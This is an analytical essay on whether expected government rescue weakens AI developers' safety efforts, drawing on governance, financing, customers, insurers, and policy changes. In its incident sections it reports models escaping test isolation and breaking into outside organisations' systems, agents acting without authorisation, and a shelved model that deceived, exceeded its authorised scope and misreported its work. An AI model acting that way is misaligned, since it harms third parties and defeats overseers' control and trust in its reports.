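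The trust has no financial stake in the company, so it isn't really a source of market discipline. That may be an advantage, because the prospect of a rescue gives trustees no reason to relax about safety if they neither gain from a successful release nor lose when the company fails. They also help choose directors, who can see test results that investors never see. But thezvi reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. While the founders remain, the trust's power over safety depends heavily on their cooperation.

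OpenAI's managers also answer to an outside body, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Under the company's October 2025 restructuring, the foundation appoints the directors of the business, and its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation has a large financial stake, having received roughly a quarter of the company. It would have less to spend on charity if a delay lowered OpenAI's value, and it could lose almost everything if an accident ruined the company.

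A board's legal power may not be enough to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. The episode shows that a partner and the staff could together reverse a decision the board had the formal right to make. It doesn't show that Microsoft opposes safety, because the board had not accused Altman of endangering anyone.

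### Partners who sell to the companies they own

Large technology companies are better placed than ordinary shareholders to judge a developer's safety because they run its models in their data centres, employ people who understand them, and have the money to investigate. Microsoft also had rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032 under the October 2025 terms, so it would have its own customers to protect if a model went wrong. Amazon and Google had large stakes too, each owning more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price.

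Amazon and Google hold shares without votes, so their influence over Anthropic comes mostly from what they supply. According to thezvi, Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, "regardless of actual usage". Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the chipmaker TSMC also bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in the private sale that accompanied the listing. Anthropic will spend much of its money on computing, so some of the $26 billion will return to these companies as sales.

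A supplier like this could lose more from a delay than from a small increase in accident risk. Suppose a chipmaker owns $10 billion of a developer's shares and earns $10 billion a year in profit from selling it chips. Extra testing would reduce the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%, but it would also cut that year's chip orders by a tenth, costing the chipmaker $1 billion. If an accident would destroy the shares and $50 billion of future profits, the testing would save the chipmaker only $0.3 billion on average, so it would prefer the developer to hurry. If an accident would instead shut down the whole industry and destroy $500 billion of the chipmaker's future profits along with the shares, the testing would save it about $2.6 billion on average, and it would support the testing. Nvidia's fall on 14 September suggests how much a supplier can lose when developers merely talk about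 slowing down.

Some suppliers could act quickly. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX has agreed to provide Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. But SpaceX owns xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, so if it cancelled and cited safety, nobody could be sure that safety was the real reason. Anthropic has also told investors that the cloud companies it depends on might favour their own models over its products.

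There is no prominent case of Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Nvidia withholding money or computing power from a developer because of its safety record, though they may have raised concerns in private.

### Lenders who mostly care about repayment

An ordinary lender gains nothing if a gamble succeeds, so lenders should be a developer's most cautious backers. Anthropic's junior debt, which it would repay only after its other borrowing, seemed to be trading at a yield of around 8.5% when thezvi wrote about the prospectus. That was about 3.5 points above the 5% that ten-year government bonds had reached in September. Lenders evidently saw some risk, but we can't tell from the yield which risk it was. Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed, so it warned that slower growth could lead it to default on its financing agreements. Lenders might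 ask for the extra 3.5 points because of that risk alone.

Even lenders who paid close attention to safety would have little effect. If the yearly chance of an accident that destroys the company rose from 0.5% to 1%, and lenders would recover nothing after such an accident, they should ask for half a percentage point more interest. On $35 billion of debt, that is $175 million a year. Under the formula from earlier sections, bringing the chance back down to 0.5% would cost the developer $690 million, about four times as much.

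One financing company buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to capefearadvisors. Holders of the guaranteed debt can look mainly at Broadcom's finances. Only the interest rate on the other $6 billion would clearly respond to Anthropic's own risk, and an extra half percentage point would add $30 million a year. Some discipline remains because Broadcom now has a reason to watch Anthropic, but Broadcom also profits when AI companies buy more chips.

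Anthropic has also borrowed through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. Most of the $104 billion loss it reported for the first nine months of 2026 reflects the increase in the notes' value as the company's valuation rose. Noteholders gain when a risky bet succeeds, so they share some of shareholders' willingness to take risks.

Debt could even push a developer to hurry, because creditors would notice a missed payment immediately but might never notice a skipped safety test. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion over a year, or about $190 million a day, whether or not it releases a new model. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion amounts to about $68 billion a year, so if a long delay drove customers away, it would have to rely on its reserves.

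Bank bondholders offer a useful comparison because their response to risk changed with government policy. A 1996 study by the economists Mark Flannery and Sorin Sorescu examined the interest that large American banks paid from 1983 to 1991 on subordinated bonds, which rank behind deposits if a bank fails. Early in that period, when investors had good reason to think the government would protect them, the interest hardly reflected differences in risk between banks. By the end, when the government had become more willing to let bondholders lose money, riskier banks paid more. Bondholders could evidently tell riskier banks from safer ones, and did so once they stood to lose money.

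Flannery and Sorescu did not claim that the higher interest made banks behave better. Their result also depends on information that AI lenders lack, since a developer's accounts don't show how likely its model is to cause a disaster the way a bank's accounts show bad loans. If governments credibly refused to rescue AI developers, lenders would probably look harder at whether the companies could repay them, but they might not learn much about the risk of rare, severe safety failures. As thezvi points out, a lender has no reason to price human extinction separately, because shares and bonds would perform identically if it happened.

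### Customers who pay for reliability

Customers have the strongest everyday influence. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each business over fees. The businesses then add safety training of their own before competing for customers.

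Each business has the following cost for every unit it sells:

c = a + b / n^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the second term is the extra cost of safety failures. In that term, n is the effective amount of safety training data, b is how much failures hurt the business, and β is how quickly the model learns to avoid them. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the extra cost. For example, if failures cost a travel agency $80 million a year with one batch of data, four batches would cut this to $40 million and sixteen to $20 million. An agency that loses more from failures will therefore pay for more data.

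*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that competition generally leads businesses offering chatbots to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits, since a safer chatbot helps each one take customers from the others. The provider of the underlying model may invest too little because it doesn't collect the full benefit of its work. Suppose that a safer model would save five businesses $100 million each and cost the provider $300 million to develop. Together, the provider and the businesses would gain $200 million. But if the provider could bargain for only half of the savings, it would receive $250 million and lose $50 million, so it wouldn't develop the model.

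In the main version of this model, accidents cost the provider nothing directly. The state therefore has no losses to take over, and its protection could not weaken the provider's reason for investing in safety. For mistakes that hurt paying customers, market discipline could survive even if a government openly promised never to penalise a developer.

But the model covers errors with limited impact and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay to stop its own chatbot from giving bad advice, but has almost no reason to pay for a lower chance that somebody else uses the same AI model to attack a power grid.

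Some safety work helps with both problems. One measure in the model is training an AI system to refuse to assist with misconduct. A business that doesn't want its chatbot to help a fraudster may pay for this training, which might also make the system slightly less useful to a terrorist. However, a developer that follows its customers' demands will stop once the remaining failures no longer bother them, and customers may never notice a few dangerous requests among billions.

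Judging by revenue, business customers do not seem to have punished the two leading start-ups much for the incidents of mid-2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 70% in the third quarter, when it disclosed the Hugging Face attack and paused some of its training. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that Brockman, the company's president, credited a doubling of its business sales. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the same quarter, even though it had admitted that its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Both might have grown faster without the incidents, and some customers may have had contracts they couldn't quickly leave. But to explain why Anthropic's growth had slowed, thezvi pointed to stronger rival models and the company's rules on keeping customers' data.

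A few customers are large enough to demand more caution. Two of them brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract. Either could have insisted on seeing the results of particular safety tests before renewing. But large customers can also push for less caution, as the Pentagon did when it used its power as a customer against Anthropic for refusing to loosen its restrictions.

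### Insurers who exclude the largest losses

An insurer could in principle meet all three conditions, since it pays for accidents and can inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Trout lists cases in which insurers have enforced safety codes, audited their customers, paid for safety research, and lobbied for stricter regulation. He also lists failures, including insurers that charged too little to win business and others that encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information.

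However, insurers usually exclude catastrophic risks from their policies, which leaves them no financial reason to ask how likely those disasters are. An insurer might ask a developer detailed questions about faulty products and privacy breaches but not whether its next model could help make a biological weapon. Trout thinks the best arrangement would be a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers themselves, that covered a few large companies for the catastrophes other policies leave out. He doubts one would appear unless the government required developers to buy the cover.

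Expected protection could be part of the reason. A developer that expects the state to cover the worst losses has little reason to buy insurance against them, so no insurer inspects its work.

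## Whether moral hazard can be seen in developers' safety conduct

A developer that cuts its testing because it expects state protection looks the same from outside as one that cuts its testing to keep up with a rival. In the formula from earlier sections, a developer with $200 billion to lose accepts a 0.5% chance of an accident if it expects no protection, and 1% if it expects to escape half the loss. It also accepts 1% if it expects no protection but a race doubles the cost of each unit of care. Either change cuts its safety work by about 30%, so an auditor who counted its safety staff and test days would get the same numbers and couldn't tell which was the cause.

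### What each explanation predicts

If developers cut care because they expect state protection, they should do so after a government raises their hopes, for example by capping liability, and restore care after a government disappoints them. If competition is the cause, the cuts should come when a rival releases a strong model or seems about to. Both kinds of event are common, so one well-timed change is weak evidence for either explanation. Suppose rivals release a major model about once a month, at irregular intervals, and governments send a notable signal just as often. A safety change made on a random date then has a 37% chance of falling within the two weeks after a rival's release, and the same chance of falling within the two weeks after a signal.

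Moral hazard should also have a larger effect on companies that officials favour, whereas competition gives those companies no special reason to loosen their precautions. But officials may prefer companies that are willing to drop restrictions, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests, in which case the favoured companies would be less careful even without the favour.

Finally, protection should weaken some kinds of safety work more than others. Suppose the same developer could also lose $20 billion in business from a product failure, such as a model that keeps giving customers wrong answers. By the same formula, it accepts a 5% chance of that. The state might spare a developer some of the damages after a disaster, but it won't bring back lost customers, so protection doesn't change how carefully the developer guards against product failures.

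| Situation | Chance of a severe accident | Chance of a product failure |
|---|---|---|
| No race and no protection | 0.5% | 5% |
| Protection spares the developer half its accident losses | 1% | 5% |
| A race doubles the cost of care | 1% | 10% |
| A race doubles the cost of care and the business lost through a product failure | 1% | 5% |

A race that only makes delay more expensive reduces both kinds of care, so it would be easy to tell apart from protection. But in the last row, the race also makes customers quicker to leave, and the result is identical to protection. Trout argues that market forces reinforce liability for accidents that hurt customers but provide too little discipline for catastrophes that hurt strangers. If he is right, the last row probably describes the AI race better than the row above it. A cut only to tail safety would then help rule out a shortage of money or general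 sloppiness, which should make products worse too, but it wouldn't show whether protection or competition was the cause.

### Promises that developers have loosened

The clearest sign of less care is a change to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. An earlier version, which PC Gamer quotes, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement.

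Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers the situation that people worried about a race have in mind, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one lacks strong safety measures.

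In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, compare the old and new versions and point out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another company passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The new version keeps every existing safeguard but weakens the commitments to future precautions. For example, Anthropic used to promise security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, and now only recommends it to the industry as a whole.

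In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. It also argued that the old policy had given it a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold for a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came round to it, mainly because they valued the extra transparency and thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow. They still think the company will mostly be assessing itself. The change is good evidence that Anthropic is less willing to bind itself, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company tested a model less.

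OpenAI had already made a similar change in April 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that the company's revised Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones. The revision also gave less weight to the danger of models that manipulate people. One critic told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". A safety researcher at another organisation thought it reasonable, because manipulation is hard to measure before release and OpenAI could deal with it through its terms of service.

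Both companies blamed competitors. A company that was testing less because it expected government protection would be unlikely to say so, so these explanations are weak evidence on their own. The conditions in the policies are better evidence because they specify in advance what would lead the company to loosen its safeguards. In both policies, the trigger is a rival's conduct, not any government action.

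### Test agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were running under reduced safeguards. OpenAI also admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

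OpenAI found more cases once it started looking for them. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, had also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had checked the fixes.

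These incidents show that several developers took too little care over their tests, but they give little indication of why. Anthropic's breaches began in April, when it was in open conflict with the government. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and OpenAI, which was on good terms with Washington, had its incident in July. Favoured and disfavoured companies made much the same mistake within a few months, which suggests an industry-wide cause. That could be the race among developers, a failure to foresee what the newest models could do, or a general expectation of leniency. The number of incidents is also a poor measure of care, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will report more of them.

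Reports about staffing are also hard to interpret. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. If the report is true, this would be the kind of cut that moral hazard predicts, since customers would never notice it. But OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and even if it did, the other teams might be doing as much of the work as before.

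### Pauses, a shelved model and outside evaluators

OpenAI also made substantial sacrifices for safety in the same months. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet immediately after the Hugging Face incident. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused part of its AI development over safety concerns.

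OpenAI also began to monitor its most capable models much more closely. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so if OpenAI had to monitor $1 billion of computing in a training run, it would spend $200 million on monitoring. A developer that stood to lose $200 billion in an accident would find this worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an accident by at least 0.1 percentage points, or by at least 0.2 points if the developer expected to escape half the loss. OpenAI's decision to pay for monitoring is hard to reconcile with a belief that accidents would cost it almost nothing, although monitoring probably has other uses, such as catching models that cheat on their tasks.

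Some of this was overdue under OpenAI's own framework, which required it to halt development of a model that reached its "Critical" level of danger. In July, outside experts had told Fortune (2026) that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack might already have reached that level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on a different model, Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had started to rewrite the framework in the meantime. OpenAI describes the new approach as broader, but a company that rewrites its rules just as they begin to constrain it could also make them easier to satisfy.

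A second pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The 11-day pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks users had authorised.

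Anthropic also paused some work. It disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September the heads of both companies pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their organisations with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR. The team has six members, and Anthropic can ask METR to black out only certain kinds of information, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic also hired the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run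 a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought OpenAI had chosen good assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Developers who were certain that no government would restrain them would have little reason to invite inspectors in. Anthropic and OpenAI probably made their pledges because they feared stricter rules, hoped rivals would match them, or wanted the scrutiny for its own sake.

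### Anthropic loosens its policy while out of favour

Anthropic's new policy took effect in the same month that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A developer in that position should have expected less government help than its rivals did, so under moral hazard it should have become more careful. Anthropic instead weakened its promises, citing competition. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

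Competition explains the episode better than expected state protection does, but not perfectly. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared, in which careless rivals advance while it holds back, "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for something it expected, so a researcher who looked for a rival's release in the preceding weeks might wrongly conclude that competition had played no part. The policy may not have been a response to the Pentagon either, because a document this detailed probably took much longer to prepare than the dispute took to come to a head. Government hostility could also have made Anthropic less careful by leaving it with less to lose.

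A bigger difficulty is that leniency and competition overlap as causes. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Anthropic therefore seems to have expected leniency and worried that it would benefit its rivals. If officials enforced the same testing rule on everyone, a careful company would lose fewer customers by waiting.

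In the formula, a company that expects leniency for itself has a higher f, while one that expects leniency for its rivals faces a higher cost of care. Suppose unregulated rivals make care 50% more expensive for a developer with $200 billion to lose. Even if it expected no protection itself, it would accept a 0.75% chance of an accident, and a rule that bound everyone could bring this back to 0.5%. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies brought the race on themselves by stalling regulation for years. Williams and Freund make a similar point more gently, arguing that if Anthropic thinks only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for it.

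The February change therefore counts against the idea that Anthropic loosened its policy because it hoped to be rescued. An industry-wide expectation of weak rules could still have made every developer less careful.

### OpenAI holds back a model while Washington is lenient

OpenAI was in a much better position with the government. It had supplied models for classified networks after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and Altman had been discussing a government shareholding with the White House for over a year. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, so the delay doesn't seem to have come from official pressure. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra one day before Trump and the heads of six companies signed an unenforceable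 accord. If expected protection had a strong effect on safety, it should be easiest to see at companies like OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic also behaved in the reverse of the way moral hazard predicts, since the company in favour with the state was holding back while the one out of favour continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that in the week OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic was arguing that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. However, OpenAI had just had the more serious incident and believed its next model might be Critical, so it had more reason to pause whatever it expected from the state.

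The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is also less informative than it looks. In an earlier example, a developer in favour with the government accepted up to a 0.71% chance of an accident, while the same developer without state involvement accepted up to 0.5%. In either case, it would shelve a model with a 2% chance. Its decision would differ only for a model with a chance between 0.5% and 0.71%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-6.1 Astra was in that range, or whether the company has released other models that it would have held back under a stricter government.

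The model's faults would also have annoyed paying customers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work. An assistant that does things nobody asked for and then misreports them is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and expecting state protection should not affect how much a developer cares about product quality. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by shelving the model. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two further models, Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and it planned to keep refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6 (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

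The decision is equally hard to explain by competition alone, because a company in a fierce race should have released its most capable model. Altman and Amodei had both called for a slower pace that month, so OpenAI may have thought its main rival was less likely to exploit a delay.

### How little two cases can settle

A rough calculation shows how much these episodes should change someone's mind. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that expected protection has a strong effect on developers' care and that it has little or none. Suppose they also think that, if the effect is strong, OpenAI was half as likely to shelve its model and Anthropic was 60% as likely to loosen its policy when it did. Together, the two episodes should lower their belief in a strong effect from 50% to about 23%. The episodes should barely change their belief in a modest effect, such as a 10% cut in safety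 work, because both would be almost equally likely with or without it.

These figures also depend on the two episodes being a fair sample. The episodes became prominent because companies and journalists publicised them, and companies have much more reason to publicise a pause than a skipped test. Suppose a developer added ten precautions over a year and dropped ten others, and the public heard about nine of the additions and one of the cuts. The developer would seem to have become far more careful, even though its care had stayed about the same.

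A pause also does not necessarily mean that a developer is taking less risk overall. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards because Astra was more dangerous than earlier models. If a model's danger triples and the developer only doubles the effectiveness of its precautions, the public is worse off even though the company has visibly done more. A researcher would need to compare each developer's precautions with the danger of its models, and the companies supply most of the evidence about both.

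### A better test

A more convincing test would follow several developers before and after a government signal with a known date, and check whether the developers it should affect most changed more than the rest. Gropp and colleagues did this for German savings banks by comparing them with banks that had never had a guarantee. For AI developers, a researcher could also compare tail-safety work with product testing inside the same company. The figures below are invented for a case in which a government has just shown that it would protect one developer.

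| Days of testing per model | Tail safety, before | Tail safety, after | Reliability, before | Reliability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that the signal favours | 30 | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Other developers | 30 | 26 | 30 | 28 |

All the developers spend two days less on reliability testing, and the favoured developer's rivals spend four days less on tail-safety testing. The race, or anything else that affects the whole industry, could explain those cuts. The favoured developer cuts its tail-safety testing by ten days, and the extra six days are the estimated effect of the signal. The estimate is right only if, without the signal, the favoured developer would have made the same cut as its rivals. A rival's release aimed at the favoured developer's main customers in the same month would break this assumption.

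Choosing the signal is difficult. It should surprise developers, who might otherwise adjust months earlier. The White House accord is a poor choice because the companies that signed it presumably knew about it in advance. The Commerce Department's export restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 are a better one. They applied to a single developer and should have lowered its hopes of lenient treatment, so if moral hazard is present, Anthropic's tail-safety work should have increased more than its rivals' in the following months. But the Hugging Face incident came within weeks of the restrictions and gave OpenAI its own reason to become more careful, which would hide some of the difference.

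Comparisons between jurisdictions could help reveal moral hazard, because a signal from one government should matter less to companies that depend on another. An American promise of leniency does not protect a Chinese developer, although faster American rivals may still affect it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers over models on the European market, so a researcher could check whether they take more care with those models than with ones they keep for internal use. If developers apply the stricter standard to all their models, this comparison would understate the effect of enforcement.

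The most serious obstacle is the small number of companies. Suppose there are five developers, each releasing four models a year, and testing time typically varies by about 15 days between models for unrelated reasons. A comparison of one favoured developer with the other four, over the year before and the year after a signal, could reliably detect only differences of about 24 days or more, so it would miss the six-day effect in the table. Ten independent signals of similar strength would lower the detectable difference to about 7.5 days, but signals a few weeks apart are not independent, because the year after one overlaps with the year before the next. For now, a study that found no effect could not rule out quite a large one.

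### The data a test would need

No developer publishes the number of days it tests each model. Companies often publish safety reports, called system cards, on the day of release, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, so the end of the process is easy to date, but the start usually isn't. On 7 August, OpenAI first disclosed that Astra might be Critical, and it began releasing the model 27 days later, on 3 September. Testing had evidently begun before 7 August, but OpenAI's other statements don't include the start date.

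The available figures for computing power can't be compared yet because they are shares of different totals. OpenAI's 20% is a share of the computing that it monitors, while Anthropic's roughly 6% is a share of its AI research computing in one sample week. If the runs that OpenAI monitors made up a tenth of its total computing, monitoring would use 2% of the total. A useful measure would require every developer to report the same share, with the same definition of safety work, several times a year.

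Late and missing reports are easier to count. Anthropic has set itself a six-month deadline for each Risk Report, so anyone can check whether it is met. Williams and Freund note that California's law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for safety and security reports. Companies must submit these mainly to officials rather than the public. Regulators could therefore run a much better test than academics, or publish the date each report arrived without revealing its contents.

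Records of changes to developers' safety policies are fairly good. Anthropic lists each version of its policy with its effective date, including three from April and May 2026, and publishes marked-up copies showing the changes. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded that between June and August OpenAI reorganised its safety page and stopped featuring its 2025 Preparedness Framework there. These records show what companies promised, but not whether they kept those promises.

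Public lists of AI incidents can be unreliable evidence of developers' safety conduct. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and summarises it with AI. Its entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) presents the break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team as fact, although OpenAI disputed it two days after the entry's date. A researcher who counted entries would record a reduction in care that may never have happened.

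Outside evaluators may eventually provide the best evidence, but their access is too new to show how developers behaved before a signal of state protection. What they can publish may also be limited. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to state whether they depended on redacted evidence, so readers know roughly how much they are missing.

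That assessment offers an unusual chance to compare a developer's promise with its conduct. Anthropic's February policy treats a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks that Anthropic's systems appear to have crossed the threshold already. If Anthropic agreed, and if later versions of its policy kept the same terms, it would have to submit any heavily redacted Risk Report to outside review, and delay further development if it had a clear lead. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and no official can overrule it.

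None of these sources records what managers expect the government to do after an accident, and the whole argument depends on that expectation. Intel's board papers contained some evidence of this kind, but they became public only through a shareholder lawsuit. An anonymous survey of managers and safety staff at several developers, repeated every few months, could measure these expectations directly and show whether they changed after a promise of leniency or a threat of punishment, even in years when no model caused harm.

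## Whether a government can make developers doubt they will be protected

A government that wanted developers to take more care could promise not to help them after an accident, or it could refuse to say what it would do. Either approach works only if developers believe the government might let them fail, but after an accident it would have strong reasons to rescue them.

### Why a refusal is hard to believe

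Suppose an accident at a large developer does $500 billion of damage to outsiders. If the government then lets the company collapse, hospitals and banks lose systems they rely on, and the economy loses another $80 billion. A rescue avoids that loss and costs the public $30 billion. As in earlier examples, a developer that expects no help spends $2.30 billion on safety and accepts a 0.5% chance of an accident, while one that expects to escape half its loss spends $1.61 billion and accepts a 1% chance.

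Before any accident, refusing help is the better policy. The expected cost of accidents is $2.9 billion a year under refusal (0.5% of $580 billion) and $5.3 billion under rescue (1% of $530 billion), and the extra safety spending under refusal offsets only $0.7 billion of the difference. After an accident, the $500 billion of damage is already done, and the government must choose between losing another $80 billion and paying $30 billion for a rescue, so it pays. The developer can predict this and ignore the government's promise to refuse help. The government therefore ends up with the worse policy, even if every official sincerely preferred refusal.

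Honest officials would still face this problem of time inconsistency. Chari and Kehoe (2013), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, modelled a government that cares only about its citizens. In their model, the threat of a costly bankruptcy gives managers a reason to perform well, so a government that could commit to a policy in advance would leave private contracts alone. A government that can't commit buys up the debt of companies in distress and renegotiates their managers' contracts, and managers who expect this perform worse.

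### Promising never to help

Several American politicians and campaigners want Congress to promise anyway that it will not rescue AI companies. AI Now Institute's *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail* calls on lawmakers to rule out a federal bailout. On 29 October 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters and 11 other House Democrats introduced a resolution opposing one, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). In November, Senator Adam Schiff argued in the Wall Street Journal that no AI company was too big to fail. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reported that he planned a similar resolution in the Senate.

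These politicians are mainly thinking of a financial bubble. But the House resolution opposes any measure to rescue "insolvent" AI firms, which would include a company bankrupted by an accident. It also says that executives who took excessive risks should repay their gains, which may matter most for safety.

The resolution would not change any law even if the House passed it. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January, and Casar wants a vote early in the next one. Its effect would depend on how much politicians would suffer for breaking their word. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that being seen as having rescued bankers hobbled the Obama administration. However, Congress approved the deeply unpopular bank rescue of 2008 a month before an election.

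A pledge would also be more believable if both parties made it, because it has to survive changes of government. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, urges Republicans to support the idea. It also warns that when a government owns part of a developer, the company has reason to expect a rescue.

If Congress promised not to bail out AI developers, it would have difficulty defining a bailout. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the US government has already begun one, citing examples such as tax credits for data centres and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft. Under that definition, Congress would be promising not to do something the government was already doing, and developers would have little reason to believe it. A narrower definition would make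 the promise easier to check but would leave officials more ways around it.

### Laws that limit emergency help

Congress might not be the one to decide on a rescue. Manríquez (2026) points out in *'Let Them Fail'* that Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the central bank lend in emergencies with the approval of its board and the Treasury secretary. The Treasury secretary can also use a reserve called the Exchange Stabilization Fund with the president's consent. Neither power requires a new vote in Congress, so binding limits on them would do more than a resolution.

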